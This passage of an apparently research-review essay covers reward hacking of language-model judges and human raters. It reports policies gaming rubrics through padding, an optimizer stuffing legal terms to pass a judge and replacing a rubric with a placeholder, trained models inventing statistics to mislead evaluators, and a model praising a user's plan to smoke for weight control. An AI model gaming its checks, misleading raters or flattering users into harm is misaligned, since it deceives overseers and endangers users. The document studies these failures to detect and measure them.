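Mahmoud and colleagues used three reference models from different developers and compared verdicts on individual criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Every prompt had its own rubric. The judge in a medical run graded about a million responses, 16 per prompt in each of five passes through the data.

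They trained one policy per subject against each of two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria when it graded the untrained policy. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their reference, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

To separate real progress from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had rejected at one checkpoint and credited at the next, 25 steps later:

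exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and all three panel members reject criteria worth 13 of that, the rate is 65%. A criterion counts as exploited only if all three reject it, so the measure leaves out cases where the panel splits.

| Subject | Weak judge, first checkpoint → end of run | Strong judge, range during the run |
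|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

The rate under the strong judge showed no upward trend, and that judge's scores stayed close to the panel's. Under the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the judge's own score kept rising. Training against the weak judge therefore produced a net gain, but stopping around step 250 would have produced a larger one.

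The exploitation rate can also rise when the policy isn't learning new ways to fool the judge. A judge's verdicts vary somewhat from one response to the next, so some criteria switch from rejected to credited by chance. Once real improvement slows, these chance credits make up a larger share of all new credits. The panel's score had levelled off by the second half of the medical run, so chance may account for part of the increase.

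Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the policies on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and the results were consistent with the panel's. Training with the weak judge raised the score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but it then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 0.319 at step 350, and it ended at 0.316.

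### How far to trust the strong judge's result

The strong judge's result is the best evidence in these experiments that judges can survive strong optimization. The policy improved, and the judge kept its accuracy over about a million graded responses. But Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can fool gpt-oss-120b badly, and their policies needed at least 700 steps to learn how. The medical runs ended after about 475 steps, although step counts from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

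The rubrics may also have helped. A refusal contains none of the facts that a medical rubric lists, so the trick that got a 9 from Liu's reference would probably get few points here. A policy would have to persuade the judge on each criterion separately.

The remaining 15–28% may not all be mistakes by the judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. In medicine, it scored 80.2 out of 100, while the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 and the weak judge scored 76.3. So when the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel may sometimes be wrong.

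The experts graded responses from GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained against these judges, so the panel may be less accurate on optimized responses.

### How judges misapply criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They used language models to describe and sort the errors. The council summary from earlier can illustrate the three main types:

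- Partial credit (36% of cases): The criterion requires the dates and the cost, but the summary gives only the dates.
- Unstated content (35%): The summary never says that the council left the bus undecided, but the judge infers it.
- Loose matching (29%): The summary mentions "a set schedule", and the judge accepts this in place of the dates.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The policies apparently produced more of the responses that judges already tended to overrate, rather than a new kind of deception like the one Liu's policies produced. A stronger judge should help with this sort of exploitation, since it makes the same errors less often.

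Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without using a stronger model, when a policy has stopped improving. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had the policy write a response, and measured how probable each token of that response was with and without the rubric. If the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to satisfy the rubrics without seeing them.

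In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The weak judges' scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no reason to stop. A developer could use the gap as a warning on tasks that nobody can check, if the rubric describes good work.

In the same test, the untrained medical policy earned 0.75 from the panel when given the rubric, about twice the best score of the policy trained against the weak judge. It could therefore write much of what the criteria required when told what to include. The rubric was not visible during training, and responses that seem to cover everything are a natural way to satisfy unseen criteria.

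### When the criteria leave something out

The nine-page council summary could pass every criterion because none limited its length. Mahmoud and colleagues found a real case like it in their medical run with the strong judge.

They had the panel models compare responses from the trained and untrained policies in two ways. With the rubric, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, asked to rate the responses for general quality, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The same models made both sets of judgments, so a difference in ability can't explain the reversal. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

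| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind that it met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues say these correlations don't prove the imbalance caused the decline.

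The strong judge reduced the damage. In one model's ratings without the rubric, the overall decline in medicine was 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, the declines were 0.31 and 1.65. But even a perfect judge of these rubrics would have had no reason to penalize most forms of padding.

HealthBench can't rule out this problem, because its score also comes from a rubric. On its prompts, the trained policy again scored higher with the rubric but slightly lower on general quality. The two kinds of judgment agreed on 58.5% of the HealthBench prompts with a clear winner in both, compared with 27.8% on the original medical prompts. Faults carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, which may explain the higher agreement, although the prompts also differed.

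The method that found the early stopping point has the same limitation. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end even as general quality fell, because the policy was still learning to write what the rubrics rewarded.

The judgments without a rubric aren't neutral either, because the models were prompted to pay special attention to factual correctness and to penalize padding. Some patients might prefer the longer, more complete answer, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask any.

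The reversal is partly encouraging for the hopeful side. When the models judged general quality in ordinary language, they identified faults that the detailed rubric omitted, much as we would expect from Barnett's argument. But nobody trained a policy against those judgments. Liu's judges also gave a single score for general quality, and policies hacked all of them. A short, broad goal may leave out less than a checklist but give the policy more room to persuade the judge.

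### Planting an error to see when a policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows beforehand which errors a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added errors of their own. They used Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and gave the policy a bonus whenever its response had a chosen feature:

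reward = judge's usual score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the feature, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the usual score stalled or fell while the total reward rose.

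They defined the onset as the first step at which the bonus had noticeably inflated the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. Because any exact threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

The onset depended on how the feature related to good work at the start. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio calculated from responses in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful responses. For example, if 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58.

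| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit features that were less common in good responses, probably because training for good responses also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them. If a feature appears mostly in bad responses, the bonus has to overcome that disadvantage first. Six runs are too few to show that this holds generally, and the policy may have been late to exploit self-praise for some other reason.

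The policies never exploited blessings in the instruction task or the fixed format in the medical one. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policies to find in the time available, which fits the premise that an error does no harm until the optimizer reaches it. But the policies needed more than 450 steps to exploit even self-praise, although the bonus was large, since a usual score above 0.5 counted as success. So a few hundred steps without reward hacking are weak evidence that a judge has no exploitable errors.

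The policies trained with a planted error lost ability in the area where they trained. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without a planted error scored 47.4, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. Arena-Hard sometimes missed such losses. Among policies trained to follow instructions, the one rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, and the one trained without a planted error scored 8.5. Yet on a separate benchmark of instruction following, they scored 23.7 and 33.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model that grades Arena-Hard may favor the same patterns that the training rewarded.

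They also tested whether an agent they built could spot the onset of hacking from training records alone, without access to the separate bonus. The agent could compare responses from different steps and run its own calculations. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed the hacking entirely in three of the six. This suggests that developers could catch some exploitation in time to correct the judge, although the planted features were much easier to recognise than a subtle factual error would be.

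### Changing the criteria from step to step

A policy can exploit a rubric more easily when the criteria are the same at every step. Yang and colleagues tried removing some of the criteria at random. For the council summary, one step might reward only the decision and the dates, and the next only the open questions and the absence of false claims, though their experiments always kept at least three criteria. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

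They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, as the reference. The test prompts came from separate benchmarks: a difficult part of HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

With the full rubric, the reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By late in the science run, every response reached the maximum length, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Random removal, which Yang and colleagues call rubric dropout, reduced the decline:

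| Share of criteria removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The policy still got worse after its peak. In science, with half the criteria removed, the score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Mathematically, random removal should be only a partial remedy. Yang and colleagues show that it leaves each response's average advantage over the others unchanged, apart from a scale factor that GRPO cancels out. It does make the reward noisier for responses whose advantage rests on a single criterion, but a response that fools the judge on every criterion would still get full marks whichever criteria remained.

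Repeated criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that doing so further improved the reference score in both subjects. Removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none, probably because too little of the goal remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse, perhaps because those are the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

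Dropout kept its advantage in runs extended to two full passes through the data, so it didn't merely delay the collapse by a few hundred steps. However, each condition had only one run, and the reference model also graded against rubrics. The experiment is therefore better evidence that dropout reduced judge errors than that it improved qualities the rubrics omit.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of training the model

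A developer can optimize against a judge without changing the policy's parameters, by having one language model rewrite another's instructions and keeping the version that the judge scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running such loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

In one case, the judge checked whether a model's explanation of a contract problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimizing model detected that the judge passed explanations more often when they contained certain legal terms, so it instructed the model writing the explanations to begin each one with a passage full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model writing the explanations was no better at finding problems in contracts.

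This took very little optimization by the usual measures. Wahi's test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and a typical run had about five rounds of rewriting. The optimizer could read the failed cases and the judge's verdicts, then work out what the judge would pass. GRPO uses only the scores and finds tricks by trial and error. The number of judged outputs may therefore greatly underestimate the optimization pressure on a judge when the optimizer can reason about the judge's feedback.

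Any test of a judge also tests the software around it, and that software contributed to a failure in another loop. The loop was meant to bring a code judge closer to human ratings, but the optimizer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 by default. Since 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the original judge's scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt.

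Wahi then rewrote the code judge's instructions over four rounds, adding tighter definitions and rules for known mistakes. Exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the initial 46.3%. Asking the judge to write its reasons before its score, instead of after, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. These results, together with Liu's failed attempts to warn gpt-oss-120b about a specific trick, suggest that adding instructions is a less reliable way to correct a judge than proponents of the hopeful position assume.

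But the evidence for Wahi's remedy is thin. The improvement was five more matches among 54 code repositories, in a single run. On the 15 repositories used to tune the judge, the same prompt reached 80% agreement, far above its result for the full set. Human engineers rated only those 15, and another language model rated the other 39.

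## Human evaluation of heavily optimized outputs

### Why people are the natural gold measure

The most direct way to check whether a heavily optimized summary is "helpful" is to ask people, because a developer who asks for a helpful summary relies on what people mean by the word. A stronger model can only estimate that meaning, and it may share the training judge's weaknesses, as Liu and colleagues' reference did.

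In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the original post to someone who could read only the summary. The resident in the council example applies much the same test.

People also have a practical advantage. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on search systems, points out that developers can build any automatic evaluator into the system it is supposed to evaluate. That includes a panel of judges or a judge from another model family. In the essay's example, someone defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-search method, so BM25 gets a perfect score whatever it finds.

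The essay reports that systems built with language-model judges improve according to human assessors, and it doesn't reject the use of judges. It objects to treating a judge's agreement with people as permanent when the systems keep adapting to the judge. It recommends collecting new human judgments in every evaluation cycle.

### What "held out" requires

Human verdicts can also become an optimization target, since reward models are trained to imitate them. They can serve as a gold measure only if developers never use them in training. Adding them to a reward model's data breaks this rule, and so does using them to rewrite the judge's prompt.

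Choosing a checkpoint by its human ratings also biases the evaluation, but less severely. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and raters compare each one with a fixed reference 780 times. The highest measured win rate will be about 2.8 percentage points too high on average. The developer therefore needs new comparisons to measure the chosen checkpoint's quality.

Raters should not know which checkpoint wrote an output or what score the judge gave it. Someone who knows that the judge gave an output a 9 may look for reasons to agree. The two outputs in a comparison should also appear in random order.

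Raters should not have seen the policy's outputs before, because people who have read hundreds of them may recognise its style and guess which output came from the trained version. A rater also shouldn't see the same request twice, because someone who has already worked out the answer will catch mistakes that a newcomer would miss.

### Human preference under increasing optimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from human comparisons. To test how much optimization the reward model could withstand, they trained a range of policies against an early version of it. They varied the penalty for KL divergence, so some policies moved much further from their starting point than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

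Light optimization produced summaries that the labelers liked more. With further optimization, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the labelers tended to prefer summaries that the reward model scored lower. Gao and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall using a model in place of human labelers. The labelers' judgments show that the decline isn't just a disagreement between two models.

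The reward model learned from the same kind of trained labeler who later rated the policies, so the labelers were not strictly held out. If anything, this should have helped the reward model predict their ratings.

Stiennon and colleagues also took care over the ratings, after labelers in an earlier project had favored summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time, the team trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Even careful people often disagree about which of two summaries is better, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

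ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with the labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on examples. On summaries from the policies optimized with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The final reward models still agreed with the labelers on 62% of comparisons between these policies' summaries.

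Part of the improvement came from length. Labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after a correction for length. Whether a longer summary is better depends on what the reader wants, so human evaluations should report results with and without the correction.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers

People can also approve of outputs more often even when the outputs haven't improved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

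The evaluators were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with experience in Python. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the initial or the trained policy.

The policies trained against three rewards. The question task used two reward models, one trained on evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming task rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

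| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Incorrect human verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward model, evaluators of the trained policy were right less than half the time when choosing between two answers.

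Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the policy was trained, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

When arguing for a wrong answer, the initial policy often started with one option and ended with the other. The trained policy argued for the same option throughout and invented more convincing evidence. When it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, an evaluator commented that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

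### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the policy had little chance to answer the questions honestly. The software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information. The reward model's input didn't include the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

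They then repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer policy model and a prompt that had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but it may not explain everything that went wrong in the original run.

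Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic because people often can't check a long source either. But their paper presents the training as standard practice and doesn't mention the cuts. The criticism seriously weakens its claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It also supports the hopeful side's prediction that a policy has less incentive to cheat when it can earn the reward honestly.

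However, the human evaluators had the full passage and still accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, which is still evidence that optimized outputs can fool hurried people.

Human approval is an unreliable gold measure if optimization makes raters accept more wrong answers. If half of a policy's answers are wrong and raters begin to accept 70% of those instead of 47%, approval rises by about 12 points with no increase in correct answers. An experimenter who saw only the approval rate would wrongly conclude that the judge had survived optimization.

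### How to make human raters harder to fool

Wen's raters had very little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Groups of three to five people with no time limit wrote the question set's answer key, so people can answer these questions when they have enough time to read.

Those people worked from the passage instead of reviewing someone else's argument. Raters could do the same by writing down their own answer before reading the policy's, much as Zhou had the judge do in mathematics. For the council summary, a rater who hasn't seen the minutes could instead take the resident's place and answer questions from the summary alone, which directly tests how useful the summary is.

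Experts should catch errors that other people miss, but they can miss many too. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced in Python and still accepted nearly half of the trained policy's wrong programs. The study didn't compare raters of different ability, so its results can't show how much better a specialist would have done.

Tools help if they check something that the policy hasn't already learned to satisfy. The programmers could run the code and write their own tests. The initial policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test, while some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The full problem set averages 34 tests per problem, and those exposed the errors. Training on the two simplest tests had apparently taught the policy to pass the kind of tests people write.

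The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. Chandna and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. A language model could explain such code to the rater, but it might introduce the errors that the human check is meant to detect. Running the program on many more inputs avoids that risk.

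Some claims are easier to check later or with more work. A rater may not know whether a cited study exists, but a librarian can find out, and a forecast for next month can be checked when the month is over. These checks can take weeks without delaying training, because training never uses the results.

Not every output needs a thorough check. Suppose ordinary raters approve 70% of a policy's outputs. Specialists then spend an hour on each of 100 approved and 100 rejected outputs, chosen at random. If they find that 20 of the approved outputs are bad and 10 of the rejected ones are good, the estimated share of good outputs is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%.

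Raters should answer separate questions about whether they like an output and whether it is correct, because satisfaction ratings from people or models can rise while accuracy falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims in a test about products for sale.

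### Seeded items with known flaws

Experimenters can also measure how easily the raters are fooled. They mix in outputs whose quality they already know and count how many of the good and bad ones the raters approve. This gives a corrected estimate:

share of good outputs = (approval rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose approval rises from 60% to 70% during training, and raters approve 90% of good outputs throughout. If the share of bad outputs they approve rises from 30% to 50%, the share of outputs that are good stays at 50%. It is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) before training and (70 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) afterwards.

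The correction becomes less precise as raters get worse. To keep the same precision in this example, the experimenter would need about twice as many ratings after training, even knowing the raters' error rates exactly.

Flaws seeded to test human evaluators must resemble the policy's own. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own policy's wrong programs. People may similarly catch mistakes that an experimenter planted but miss those that training made persuasive.

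A better source of seeded items is the trained policy's own wrong answers on tasks with an answer key. Raters would see these answers from each checkpoint without knowing which tasks have a key. This still assumes that raters are about as easy to fool on tasks without a key, which becomes doubtful when those tasks are much more open-ended.

### Human checks of policies trained against judges

The experiments by Stiennon and Wen used reward models or simple tests during training. In two studies from 2026, people rated policies trained against language-model judges.

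In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for about 800 steps. The reward combined a rubric score and an overall mark, both from the judge Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with automated checks of explicit requirements such as length. Three non-experts and four language models then compared the trained policy's responses with the untrained policy's on 150 prompts, mostly writing tasks and difficult user requests. They picked the better response without knowing which policy had written it.

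| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Untrained policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Four models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

The people called many more ties than the models did. Excluding ties, the people preferred the trained policy in 76 of 89 pairs (85%), and the models preferred it in 95 of 115 (83%). So when the models picked a winner, they didn't favor the trained policy more strongly than the people did.

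This is good evidence that training against a judge produced work that people prefer. The sample is small, but 76 wins to 13 is far too lopsided to be chance. But the three raters came from within the organization, and Weng and colleagues call the exercise a diagnostic check rather than a definitive evaluation.

It also tests only for a net gain, because the raters compared one trained policy with its starting point. A policy whose performance had peaked 300 steps earlier could still win that comparison easily. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy, for example, still scored well above the untrained one on HealthBench after its decline.

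In the other study, people checked the model that measured the results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 chat models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge. The judge predicted how satisfied simulated users would be, and some of these users wanted approval for harmful choices. One trained model told an aspiring fashion model that taking up smoking to control her weight was "really smart and empowered".

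A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how far each response exploited the user in this way. To check its ratings, the three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing which model wrote each one, at which training step, or how GPT-4.1-mini had scored it. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4.1-mini and the researchers and 0.81 among the researchers.

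That supports using GPT-4.1-mini to track changes during training, though it tended to rate harmful advice as milder than the researchers did. The researchers chose responses with a wide range of scores, which makes high agreement easier to achieve. The deliberately unhelpful responses in Landesberg's test had the same effect. The researchers compared the judge that supplied the reward only with another language model, not with human ratings, and the two models agreed poorly. Eshuijs and colleagues say this is because predicting satisfaction is subjective.

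Even a perfect judge of user satisfaction would have rewarded some of the harmful advice, because the users wanted it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer chooses the wrong goal, but it doesn't test whether a judge can apply a well-chosen goal correctly.

Of these four studies, only the one from 2020 reports human preferences at several strengths of optimization, and it trained its policies against a reward model. The two 2026 studies don't report how human ratings of a policy changed across checkpoints, so they can't show a late decline. They also didn't use outside experts.

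Agreement on ordinary outputs is much better documented. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human labels on fixed sets of outputs. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts compared in pairs, a judge with 85% raw agreement scores only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

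Part of the difference probably comes from ties, since the 85% excludes pairs that people called equal. If two raters choose between two equally common options, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Experimenters who compare a judge with people at different checkpoints should use a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, because the share of ties and easy pairs may change as the policy improves.

### How many comparisons each checkpoint needs

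Suppose raters compare a trained policy with a reference and truly prefer it with probability p. The number of comparisons needed to tell p from 50% is roughly

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a win rate of 55%, n = ((0.98 + 0.418) ÷ 0.05)², or about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
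|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

These figures assume that every comparison has a winner. If raters call 40% of pairs a tie, as Weng's did, getting 780 decisive comparisons requires about 1,300 pairs. At Wen's limit of ten minutes per program, rating 780 pairs would take at least 130 hours per checkpoint, compared with 150 hours for Wen's entire human study.

The comparisons must also be independent. Three ratings of the same pair contain less information than ratings of three different pairs, because the raters react to the same strengths and faults. If m raters judge each pair and their verdicts have correlation r, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With three raters and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1.8, so the experiment needs about 1,400 ratings of 470 pairs. Reusing a request for many pairs causes a similar problem.

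Detecting a late decline takes far fewer comparisons when evaluators compare the late checkpoint directly with an earlier one instead of comparing each with a reference. Suppose the policy beats the reference 60% of the time at its peak and 55% at the end. Detecting that drop from the two win rates takes about 1,530 comparisons per checkpoint, or 3,060 in total. Under a standard model of pairwise contests, the peak version should beat the final one about 55% of the time, so about 780 direct comparisons would suffice.

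The experimenter should name the two checkpoints in advance. Testing ten checkpoints and reporting the worst would often produce a false alarm, and a simple correction for ten tests raises the number of comparisons needed at each checkpoint from 780 to about 1,330.

An experiment that finds no decline may also have missed one. If raters prefer each version in exactly half of 780 comparisons, the margin of error is 3.5 points either way, so the later version's true win rate could be as low as 46.5%. Anyone who claims that a judge survived optimization should therefore state how large a decline the experiment could have missed.

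### Which outputs the raters should see

A random sample of outputs is the right way to estimate a policy's average quality, but it can miss the judge's worst errors. Suppose 2% of outputs fool the judge, and all of them score in the top tenth. A random sample of 100 outputs contains two of them on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A sample of 100 from the top tenth contains about 20.

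Optimization favors the outputs that the judge scores highest. Choosing the best of 64 outputs for each request gives a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the current policy, by the usual formula. Human ratings of the chosen outputs may therefore reveal a decline in quality before training reaches it, although training can discover tricks that don't appear in 64 samples.

Experimenters can sample the highest-scoring outputs separately from the rest, then weight the results by each group's share of all outputs. Suppose raters find that 55% of outputs from the highest-scoring tenth are good, compared with 70% of the rest. The policy's overall quality is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 70%, or 68.5%. Although that figure looks healthy, the outputs the judge scores highest are worse than the others, so selecting more strongly for high scores would lower quality.

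Some requests are easier than others, so the same check should also compare outputs for the same request. The policy writes eight outputs, and a rater compares the one the judge scores highest with one of the other seven, chosen at random. If raters prefer the top-scored output 70% of the time at the start of training, 47 decisive comparisons are usually enough to confirm that it beats a random alternative. Repeating the test at later checkpoints measures how well the judge still distinguishes better outputs from worse ones, as rated by people. A win rate that falls to 50% means that the judge can no longer do this, even if the policy's average quality is still high.

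This test fails when the judge gives almost every output full marks, as Liu's judges eventually did. The scores then don't identify a single best output, so the raters can only sample at random from the outputs with full marks.

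## How the results change with the size of the judge and the model it scores

### Three trends in size

Forecasts about judges mostly concern models more capable than those in the experiments, so they rely on a trend. "Scaling up" can mean three things here:

- The judge grows while the policy stays the same.
- The policy grows while the judge stays the same.
- Both grow, and the ratio of their sizes stays the same.

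For a developer training a small model, the effect of using a larger judge matters most, because much larger judges are already on sale. Doubters worry mainly about what happens when the policy grows and its judge doesn't. This happens with human raters, who don't improve as models do, and similarly when a developer grades a new model with last year's judge. No larger judge exists for the most capable models, so the hopeful forecast for them depends on what happens when the judge and policy grow together. When the policy serves as its own judge, as in DeepSeek's method, the two are always the same size.

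Results for the first two trends aren't enough to determine the third. Suppose each doubling of the judge's size lowers the share of bad outputs it accepts after training by b points, and each doubling of the policy's size raises that share by c points. Doubling both then changes the share by c − b points, so it falls by 6 points if b = 10 and c = 4, and rises by 6 if those values are swapped. If b = c, the share depends only on the ratio of the two models' sizes, and if c = 0, it depends only on the judge's size.

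The answer also depends on which outcome the experimenter measures. The peak gold score is the best quality the policy reaches. The onset is the training step at which the policy first fools the judge at a stated rate, and the plateau is the rate of fooling once it levels off. These outcomes can move in different directions. A larger policy usually reaches a higher peak because it starts out better at the task, even if it ends up fooling the judge just as often.

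### Wang's twelve pairs

Wang tested whether the capability gap or the judge itself determines how fast and how far a policy fools its judge. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the word problems in GSM8K. Four judges, each at least as large as either policy, scored both. Wang also paired the smaller policy with three more judges, and the larger policy with one judge smaller than itself. This gave 12 pairs and 42 training runs of 150 to 250 steps.

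The judges saw each problem and solution without a reference answer and replied "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

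To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang calculated a fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) ÷ (1 − initial rate)

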